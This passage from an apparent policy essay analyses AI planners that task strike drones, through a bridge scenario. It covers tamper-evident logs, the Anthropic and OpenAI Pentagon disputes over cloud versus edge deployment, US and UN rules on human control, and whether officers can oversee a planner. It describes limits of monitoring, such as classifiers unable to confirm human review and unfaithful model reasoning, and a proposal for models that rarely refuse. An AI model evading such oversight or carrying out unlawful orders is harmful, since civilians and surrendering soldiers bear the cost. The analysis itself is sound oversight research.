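After a strike on the wrong vehicles, investigators need to know which part of the hierarchy failed. Suppose the twelve drones have hit a friendly column on the western road. The planner may have marked the wrong road, jamming may have led the drones to misjudge their position, or an intruder may have changed the coordinates before the planner signed them. The wreckage would look the same in each case, but each failure needs a different fix. If the drones are gone and the planner has deleted its notes, the armed force may fix the wrong part and make the same mistake again.

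A drone in good radio contact can send its camera images back before it explodes, but a jammed drone's images are destroyed with it. The strikes that no officer could watch would therefore often leave the least evidence, even though armed forces have legal duties to investigate some of them.

Wiping memory also makes it harder, though not impossible, to learn from mistakes. Drexler recommends that machines send their experience to a central team, as makers of self-driving cars already arrange, instead of learning separately. With $N$ machines, the team gathers a given amount of experience in $1/N$ of the time one machine would take. If the team corrects each new kind of error as soon as one machine makes it, any particular machine has at most a 1 in $N$ chance of making that error, or 2.5% for forty drones.

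The calculation assumes that the errors come one at a time and that someone has a record of the first. Both assumptions may be false at the bridge, where twelve drones strike within a minute. If a new camouflage net fools all twelve, the correction comes too late for that attack. It may not come at all if the technicians wipe the surviving drones before copying their data.

Some information has to be kept because people's lives depend on it. Suppose the crew of a damaged vehicle climbs out with their hands up at 03:04, and a scout sees them surrender. They are no longer lawful targets. Four more drones arrive at 03:08 with taskings that describe only the vehicle. The record of the surrender has to reach those drones, and tomorrow's planner too if the crew is still waiting in a ditch beside the road. A planner with its memory wiped would have to recognise the surrender again from new images,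 at night, with the men now lying down.

### A forgetful weapon with a lasting log

An armed force could keep the benefits of a stateless drone and still preserve the evidence by storing the log at headquarters. The drone would start each mission with no memory of earlier ones, and the log would contain each tasking, each approval and a short report the drone sent before it struck.

The report has to be small. Over a link that carries 100 kilobits a second, it would take 80 seconds to send 1 megabyte of images, which is one compressed 50-kilobyte image for each of the last 20 seconds. A 200-byte record of the drone's position, the time, the recognition score and the tasking number would take less than 0.02 seconds. Investigators would lose the pictures but could still check whether the drone was on the road the planner had marked.

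When jamming prevents even that, the drone can store its report on board. Encryption can resolve much of the apparent conflict with zeroisation. The drone would encrypt each record with a public key, which cannot decrypt it, and the matching private key would stay at headquarters. An enemy who captured the drone could not read the report, so the drone would not need to erase it. If the warhead explodes, however, the report survives only in a recorder strong enough to withstand the blast, and such a recorder adds weight and cost to a cheap drone.

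The log also needs protection from people on the commander's own side. One common method links the records in a chain. Each new record $r_n$ gets a short digital fingerprint $d_n$, which a function $H$ calculates from the record and the previous fingerprint:

$$d_n=H(d_{n-1},\,r_n)$$

If someone later changes the coordinates in record 12, the fingerprints of that record and every later one no longer match. That person could recalculate them all, so an inspector outside the command should regularly receive a copy of the newest fingerprint. The recalculated fingerprint would then differ from the inspector's copy.

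The chain can show that nobody has changed a record, but not that the record was true or complete. Numbering the taskings consecutively would reveal a missing one. Recording the planner's reasons is harder because, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns, a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The log should therefore include the exact model version and the full prompt. Investigators could then run the same request a hundred times and see how often the planner marks the wrong road.

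Existing rules cover parts of such an arrangement. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the harm that interference could cause, and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI call for auditable methods and data sources. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems but exempts systems that serve only military purposes. Anti-tamper and logging rules can conflict, because erasing a drone's data to protect its secrets can also destroy the records an investigator would need.

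Finally, the planner should be able to add to the log but not read it. Otherwise the log would become part of $h$, and the planner would still have access to the eight aborted attacks. The planner should learn about aid posts and surrenders from a separate list, and an officer should check each entry before removing it. Adding a place should be quicker than removing one, because a false entry may keep the commander from attacking a target, while a missing one may lead to a strike on the wounded. An enemy could exploit this by making an ammunition store look like a clinic, so officers would have to review old entries as well as new ones.

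## Is it a safeguard to keep the capable model off the weapon?

Another proposed safeguard is to run the planner, the capable model, in a distant data centre (the cloud) and put only simple software on or near the weapon (the edge). In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came to opposite conclusions about whether this keeps a model out of autonomous killing. The attack drones in the bridge example also carry no capable model, so we can use it to test which company was right.

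### How the two companies came to disagree

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

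The negotiators had also discussed a compromise that would keep Claude in the cloud, where it could analyse intelligence before an operation but would not make the decision to kill. Hvylya, a Ukrainian site that relays The Atlantic's reporting, says Anthropic quickly rejected this because it saw the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can link drones to data centres, and armed forces will want to keep those links because better models make the drones more useful. The account comes from one unnamed source, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the source.

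Anthropic objected to such weapons only for now. Amodei's complaint was that today's models are not reliable enough. Transformer reports that he thought the weapons might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will run its models only in the cloud, and argues that this "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The reasoning is that a fully autonomous weapon has to carry its own model, because it must decide in real time in battle and an enemy can cut its link to a data centre.

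### What the contract rules out

One of OpenAI's announced red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. The contract clause it published is narrower. It says that the Pentagon will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control". Most of these words leave room for argument:

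| Words in the clause | What they could exclude at the bridge | What they could leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "independently" | A planner that sends drones with no officer involved | A planner whose overall plan an officer approved at 01:30 |
| "direct" | Choosing where each drone strikes | Turning an officer's spoken order into taskings, if the Pentagon calls this translation |
| "autonomous weapons" | Drones that choose among the vehicles they find | The same drones, if an operator has selected the six vehicles |
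| "requires human control" | Strikes for which a rule demands human control | All other strikes |

The condition about human control matters most, because the Pentagon could argue that the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its policy are not the same as human control. If so, the clause might not rule out anything at the bridge. But exercising judgment over a strike arguably requires some control of it. The published text doesn't define "human control".

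The rules could also change. OpenAI says a later change would not loosen the limits, because its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't achieve this. Courts normally read "applicable law" as the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had contracts that required them to comply with applicable statutes, and Congress later changed the accounting rules they relied on. The Supreme Court held that the contracts had not frozen the old rules, although the government might owe damages for changing them.

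Parties who want an agreement to stay tied to current law, even if the law later changes, usually include an explicit clause, and Howard and Versweyveld find none in the published text. The text cites the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but they read this as a description of the directive's testing rules, not a promise to keep them. A change in policy is a more immediate concern than a change in law, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without asking Congress.

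The unpublished parts of OpenAI's agreement could be stricter. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. In September, OpenAI told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, without mentioning the condition about human control. The published clause doesn't support so broad a statement, and outsiders can't check whether another clause does.

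The published contract wording doesn't mention the cloud either. OpenAI describes that limit separately, as part of how it will deploy the system.

### What a distant planner can do

OpenAI is right that a model in a distant data centre would make a poor pilot. A signal takes at least 80 milliseconds to travel to a data centre 8,000 kilometres away and back through optical fibre, and about half a second through a geostationary satellite. In half a second, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 8 metres, which is enough to miss a vehicle, and the model's computing time adds to the delay.

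The planner at the bridge works on a scale of minutes, so a half-second delay makes almost no difference to it. It doesn't need a fast link either. The tasking for attack drone 23 would fit in about 1,000 bytes, and a slow link of 10 kilobits a second could carry all twelve taskings in about ten seconds. Video from the scouts needs far more capacity, but the scouts could send short reports of what they have recognised instead.

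If the link is good, the planner can do everything it does in the earlier versions of the example, including sending new taskings by 03:03 so that the second strike comes before the vehicles reach the refugees.

Now suppose the link works for only the first minute of every five. The scout's report reaches the planner at 02:50, and if planning takes half a minute, the taskings arrive before 02:51, in time for all twelve drones to strike at 03:00. The planner then receives word of the refugees, but the link drops before the scouts can report that two vehicles have survived. It receives that report at 03:05 and sends four more drones, which arrive at 03:10, when the vehicles are among the refugees. The planner can therefore start an attack over an intermittent link but may not be able to correct it in time.

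If the commander expects jamming all night, the planner could prepare at 01:30 by storing a standing tasking on each drone to strike armoured vehicles anywhere on the last 4 kilometres of the eastern road, between 02:00 and 05:00, when a scout gives the signal over local radio. This covers five times as much road as drone 23's original tasking, for twelve times as long. While the jamming lasts, nobody can add a rule about people on foot. The planner may have been out of contact for an hour by the time the column arrives, but it still chose the road, the hours and the kind of target.

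In this last case, the model's distance from the weapons makes them more autonomous, because the planner has to give them broader instructions in advance. The armed force could avoid this by moving the model closer, perhaps to a server at a headquarters 20 kilometres from the bridge. Hvylya reports that one aim of the Pentagon's cloud programme is to move computing closer to the fight. Such a server might count as cloud under one contract and edge under another, which fits Anthropic's description of a gradient between the two.

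OpenAI's claim is true if "powering" a weapon means running the software that recognises the target and steers the final dive. But a small vision model can already do that, and a weapon can meet the US definition of an autonomous weapon without a capable model on board. A drone that meets it could contain no OpenAI software and still receive its target area from an OpenAI model. The company's technology had already come close to this role in the Orchestrator challenge, where it was to translate spoken orders for a swarm.

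Horowitz considers language models unsuited to powering autonomous weapons. Models that were tested at flying drones in simulation made decisions slowly, which supports his view. If he is right, a promise to keep such models off weapons gives up very little, because few armed forces would want to put them there, though Scout AI's vehicles do carry language models. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz is less worried about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. The software behind a dashboard can run entirely in the cloud rather than on a weapon.

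### What cloud hosting gives the supplier

Cloud hosting does give the supplier control over its model. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the protections around the model. These include classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, which the company can update. It also says that its security-cleared staff will be involved and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. A company would have much less control over a copy of its model on a drone that had already launched. An enemy who captured the drone could also study or copy the model, which can't happen if the model never leaves the data centre.

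Monitoring has limits, though. At the bridge, a classifier could read the tasking's approval field, "Duty officer, whole plan, 01:30", but it couldn't tell whether the officer had studied the map or pressed a button half asleep. Transformer cites a source who told The Verge that OpenAI's classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed a strike, and could not block an action that the government considered legal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions".

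The war in Iran suggests that a supplier may know little about how its model is used. According to The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude there, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in the strike that killed about 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI may be better informed, because its amended contract allows its engineers to work inside combatant commands. That would also bring them much closer to the fighting than the phrase "cloud-only" suggests.

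A battle can move faster than a supplier can withdraw its model. If OpenAI shut off the planner at 02:58, the twelve drones would still strike at 03:00, as they would if the planner refused to continue, and the system best placed to recall them would be gone. A supplier can withdraw its model more safely between operations, but the Pentagon now buys from several companies and could use another model as the planner.

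### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon sees the supplier's control as a danger. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes a judge who found that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised military work. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". On this view, the features that make cloud hosting a safeguard for OpenAI also let a company interfere with a war.

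Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also argues that some defences need automation. His example in Pirate Wires is missile defence, where AI might have to distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. He says Anthropic was open to this use. Missile defence is a strong case for speed, since people may not have time to review each missile. It also supports Anthropic's technical argument, because the model that chooses the target need not be on the interceptor.

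*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, and the Pentagon says that no active contract with the company contains it. Even on their account, someone at the Pentagon proposed it. A planner that rarely refuses would be less likely to stop at an unlawful order, whether it ran on the weapon or elsewhere.

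### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August and called the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The ruling permanently blocks the wider campaign against Anthropic, such as the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with it, but lets the Pentagon choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

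On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way under the second law, by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

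*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael estimated on 10 September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had been moved off Anthropic's models. He gave the estimate eight days after the original 180-day deadline for removing them. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. In October, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Palantir's technology chief considered the replacement complete and said it had not affected operations. Palantir sells the software that Claude had run in, so it has an interest in saying so.

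OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreements to supply models for classified networks. The lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so a win for the company would not change what those agreements allow a cloud-hosted planner to do.

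## At which level do law and policy require human judgment?

OpenAI's published clause depends on whether another rule requires human control of a strike. No rule in force specifies the level of a hierarchy at which a person must decide. The law of war places duties on people who plan or decide on attacks, US policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment, and UN talks in November 2026 ended without binding rules. The law and the policy become harder to apply when software does the planning.

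### What the law asks of people who plan attacks

Three duties matter most at the bridge. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if the facts change. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places most of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

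The planner at the bridge plans attacks in the ordinary sense, but it can't owe anyone a legal duty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a negotiating draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The duties therefore fall on whoever lets the plan go ahead, and that person needs information that mostly sits with the planner:

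| Duty | What a person has to know | Where that information is |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military targets | What the object is, and what has happened to it since someone first identified it | The drone can recognise an armoured vehicle; the planner may know that its crew has surrendered |
| Avoid excessive civilian harm | The likely harm from all the strikes, and the value of stopping the column | The planner, and the commander who knows why the bridge matters |
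| Choose the method least dangerous to civilians | Which other places, times and weapons would work | The planner |
| Cancel if the facts change | The latest view of the target | The scouts and the planner, then only the drone in the last seconds |

Even distinction can depend on more than a camera image. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A drone's camera would show the same bus both times. The ICRC would therefore limit autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

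Proportionality depends most on seeing the whole attack. Suppose each of the twelve strikes has an independent 5% chance of killing a civilian in the houses along the road. Each drone could register a risk of at most 5%, but the chance that at least one strike kills a civilian is 46%. The military advantage also depends on the whole attack, because destroying one vehicle achieves little if the other five cross. Several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they would measure the advantage from the attack as a whole.

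Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that this body of law assumes that a person can state the facts that made a target lawful. On this view, an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because nobody can inspect how the model chose it. This overstates the problem for distinction, since an officer can see six armoured vehicles in a scout's picture without knowing how the planner found them. The objection is stronger for proportionality, because the officer can't tell from a picture of the column whether the planner counted the people in the houses.

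### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A person must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The commander at the bridge has decided why and, for the most part, where to use the weapons, has set a three-hour window for their use, and has left the planner to decide how to use them. The directive doesn't make clear whether this much human involvement is enough.

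It is more specific about who must approve a new weapon. Senior officials review an autonomous weapon system twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second. Several kinds of system are exempt:

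- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks by engaging objects, not people
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

None of these exemptions would cover drones that choose among the vehicles they find on a road. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

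Outsiders know little about how strictly officials apply the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that congressional researchers in 2019 knew of no weapon that had gone through it. It also noted that a Pentagon official would not discuss individual systems in January 2023. Congress has since required annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029.

The directive's January 2023 text was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change. The definitions became controversial in 2026 because they were central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Transformer wrote that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and that the directive prohibits neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security argued for updating the definitions without replacing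 them.

Some of the confusion is about whether supervised weapons count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service equates lethal autonomous weapons with "full autonomy" and contrasts them with weapons that a person watches and can stop. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and engage targets without further input. If an officer watches the drones at the bridge and can recall them, the directive still treats them as autonomous weapons, but a contract that bars only "fully autonomous" weapons might allow them.

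### Which part is the autonomous weapon?

Suppose the planner picks the six vehicles itself and gives each drone one exact vehicle to hit. Each drone then engages a target but doesn't select it, so on its own it isn't an autonomous weapon. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because no person selected the target. The planner selects targets but has no warhead, so on its own it may not count as a weapon system. Only the planner and the drones together select and engage targets without a person.

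The choice also affects what "once activated" means in the directive. If the weapon is the drone, someone activates it at launch at 02:55. If the weapon is the whole hierarchy, the officer activates it at 01:30 by approving the plan, and the hierarchy makes every later choice of target without further intervention.

The planner's selections do not count as the officer's just because the officer operates it, though a programme manager who wanted to avoid the senior review could argue that they do. Somebody switches on every autonomous weapon, so by that reasoning no weapon would be autonomous. Treating the planner and the weapons as one system also fits the US military's broad definition of a weapon system.

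The UN expert group's December 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final report, adopted in September 2026, instead describes components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, explains why the change could matter. A weather station may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might still operate together.

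Under the older wording, a supplier could have compared its planner to the weather station, because an officer can type a drone's tasking by hand. The final wording makes that argument harder. It may also cover the scouts, the map server and any other component that could contribute to a strike, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the new phrase meant the same as the old one, but Sari doubts it.

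### The bridge under three arrangements

The answer for the bridge also depends on what a person approves. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If a person approves only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, that approval does not take the system outside the definition. The US draws a similar distinction.

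| What the officer approves | Under the US directive | Under the UN wording | Who has weighed the civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target, from the scout's pictures after 02:50 | Semi-autonomous, if no mode skips the approval | Probably outside, unless the system is capable of working without the officer | The officer, using pictures a few minutes old |
| The whole plan, at 01:30 | Autonomous | Inside | The officer, without knowing about the column or the refugees |
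| Only the goal | Autonomous | Inside | No person, for the particular attack |

When an officer approves each target, the planner can still find and rank possible targets, because the directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to do this as long as the operator makes the decision. But the directive requires a senior review if the same software has a setting that skips the officer, even if nobody plans to use it. The UN wording could apply more broadly, because the chair said it depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. A separate problem is whether an officer who clicks "approve" has really judged the target.

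An officer who approves the plan at 01:30 can't have selected vehicles that no scout sees until 02:50, but the approval can still be a real legal judgment. Officers have long scheduled artillery fire hours ahead, using limits on place and time to keep the results close to what they expected. The limits at the bridge don't account for the refugees, so meeting the duty to cancel an attack when the facts change requires either an officer who is awake to cancel it or a rule written in advance for that case.

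Commanders ordinarily approve only the goal when their subordinates are human. A commander can tell a lieutenant to hold the bridge because the lieutenant then plans the attack and takes on the legal duties of planning. If an AI planner takes the lieutenant's place, those duties remain with a commander who may know nothing about the attack. This arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with the law of war, although the directive does not rule it out.

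### The UN talks

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should provide this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time and that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement.

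Two of these measures are weak if the "system" is a single drone. A one-way attack drone can make only one engagement, so a limit on engagements has an effect only if it applies to the whole fleet of forty. The drone also never changes its own tasking. The planner does that at 03:01, when it sends four more drones to a new stretch of road. If the system includes the planner, an officer may have to approve the new stretch. Turkey recorded a looser reading of the final text, in which machines may act alone within parameters that a person authorised earlier. Under that reading, an officer who had authorised the last 4 kilometres of the road at 01:30 would not need to approve the new stretch.

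The expert group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgment, but that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening it. The final version dropped references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. It also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which the ICRC had called essential in August. These four omissions may be the most serious for a hierarchy, because a language model can produce different plans from the same order.

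The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. The attack on the armoured column would comply with both of its proposed limits, as long as the drones recognise vehicles correctly. But neither limit would stop the drones from hitting tanks whose crews had surrendered.

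The Review Conference ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, without success. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block a treaty.

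The main positions in September, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript and in the record of the expert group, were far apart:

- Austria wanted negotiations to start at once and said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.
- Russia accepted human control as important but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own form of control.
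- China supported developing rules within the CCW through consensus. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls its longer record strategically ambiguous.
- The United Kingdom praised the report and wanted further work within the CCW, grounded in existing law.
- Turkey opposed a binding treaty and denied that "control" meant constant direct control in every phase.

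The United States does not support a ban. Its officials have argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. In a January 2026 memo, according to Hiebert, Hegseth foresaw the use of AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which would include the planner's work at the bridge.

### Reviewing the parts and the whole

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States run these reviews themselves and rarely publish them. The United States requires its own legal reviews under the directive, including reviews of modifications.

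A hierarchy makes it unclear what to submit for legal review. Lawyers would certainly review the attack drone, but they might never see the planner if the armed force bought it as office software. Sari points out that the new UN wording could extend Article 36 to components that are neither weapons nor means of warfare, though it isn't clear that states intended this.

A software update can create a fault that careful reviews of the drone and the planner both miss. Suppose the drone's maker retrains the recognition model, and the new version gives everything higher scores. A farm tractor that used to score 84% now scores 91%. The maker recommends raising the minimum score from 90% to 95%, and reviewers test the drone at 95% and pass it. The planner has not changed, so nobody reviews it again, and it keeps setting the minimum at 90% in every tasking, which leads the drones to attack tractors.

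The directive requires a new senior review if changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings take it substantially outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes need tests to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. The UN draft also called for reviews of modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Raising a drone's scores might count as such a modification. Keeping a number in the planner unchanged would not look like a modification unless the reviewers had defined the planner and drones as one system.

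Reviewing every combination of planner and drone software takes work. If the planner's supplier issues an update each month and the drone's maker issues one each quarter, on different days, the pairing changes 16 times a year. An armed force could have the drones reject taskings from any planner version that nobody has tested with the drones' software. The digital signature on each tasking could carry the version number. An urgent repair would then have to wait for the joint test, but the directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly when it behaves in unintended ways.

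### Investigating a wrong strike

The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of the gravest violations and bring them before a court. The December 2025 draft would have also required states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on possible violations of the law involving autonomous weapons. The chair later shortened the paragraphs on accountability. He said that one of them now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

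Investigators normally judge a commander's decision by the information available at the time, so the records they need from the bridge depend on what the commander approved. They need the pictures on the screen if the commander approved each target, or the plan and the map as they stood at 01:30 if the commander approved the plan. A commander who approved only the goal can truthfully say that nobody mentioned refugees. Investigators would then have to ask whether it was reckless to give the planner so much freedom, which is much harder to prove than a bad decision about a particular strike.

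The original mistake may also be years old. An article in Responsible Statecraft cites law professor Laurie Blank's point that a classification error can enter a model during training, long before anyone dies from it. The article proposes independent investigations with compulsory access to the evidence, as in civil aviation. Armed forces would probably resist outside investigators, but their own would need similar access because the model and its training records may belong to a company that has since replaced that version.

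## Is human oversight of the planner sufficient?

An officer who catches a bad plan before launch prevents a strike that investigators could only explain afterwards. If an armed force can spare only one person to check a hierarchy, there are good reasons to have that person check the planner.

The planner has more context than any one drone. It may have a scout's report that a crew has surrendered, while a person watching drone 23's camera would see only the vehicle. People can also read the planner's output. An officer can compare a marked stretch of road with a map, but nobody can do that with the numbers inside a recognition model. One check also covers every effector. If the planner marks the western road by mistake, one officer who notices can stop all twelve drones, whereas twelve operators watching separate cameras would each have to notice within the same minute.

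All this assumes that the officer is in a position to judge the plan, has time to do it, and doesn't simply press "approve".

### Does judgment move to the planner?

Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that the officer is in a position to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* she argues that four features make agents built on language models attractive for combining battlefield data and managing a battle, and that the same features take judgment away from people. Applied to the bridge, they look like this:

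| Feature | What the planner might do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Accept a lower recognition score because tree shade confused the camera last time | When the evidence is good enough, and when to ask an officer |
| Interpretation | Choose between a scout's report of six vehicles and a patrol's report of "a small column" | What the reports mean |
| Goal-directedness | Break the order into subgoals and reorder them when refugees appear | What the commander's intent requires now |
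| Dynamic memory | Allow strikes closer to civilian cars because half the drones turned away last night | Which past events count, and for how much |

Memory also makes the planner's mistakes harder to recognise. If the planner treats two similar-looking columns differently, an observer can't easily tell whether it had more information about one of them or made an error.

Davidovic's minimum standard for human judgment is that somebody's judgment must be among the first things we would mention in explaining why an outcome happened. How the planner combined the reports mostly explains why the drones hit these vehicles and not others, and the officer's approval explains little. Since the main proposals for governing AI weapons all call for human judgment, Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't justifiably use such agents for these jobs in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future.

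One of three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the system. She agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but thinks judgment can be too remote from the result. When a planner keeps rewriting its own subgoals, the developers' and commander's intentions may not explain what it does.

She takes seriously the objection that an officer could instead monitor the planner as it works, but doubts that a person could follow so much processing in real time without help from another AI system, which would do some interpreting of its own. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee an AI that oversees the planner.

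The remaining objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passes on the evidence against him but leaves out his video-supported alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but the officer's omission explains the wrongful charge.

This comparison is also the weakest part of her argument. Commanders have always relied on facts that other people selected, so by her standard a colonel reading a human staff's summary might not exercise much judgment either. She could answer that the staff are people, so the judgment remains human. That is a good answer if the aim is to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show that strikes would be less safe with an AI planner. A prosecutor can also ask for the whole file, and an officer who can open the scouts' raw video doesn't depend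 entirely on what the planner selected.

Davidovic also moves too quickly from the claim that the planner explains much of the outcome to the claim that human judgment explains almost none of it. If, out of every ten plans, an officer rejects one and moves the strike to a different road in another, the officer's judgment affects who gets hit.

The planner's initiative can also be limited by having the drones reject every tasking that lacks the officer's own digital signature. Davidovic is right that a language model has to interpret a written rule about when to consult a person, but a signature check leaves the planner nothing to interpret. She recommends guardrails of this kind herself, including parts of the control software that no language model interprets, which is hard to reconcile with her view that the risk probably can't be mitigated.

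Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges that it's unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. She found no public evidence, for example, that Anduril's Lattice has a language model at its centre. Whether officers can catch a planner's errors is partly an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how much time they have.

### How many decisions can one officer check?

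O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. They had the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings intelligence together and supports command and control. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about 430 a day, which would give the same reviewer about 200 seconds per target.

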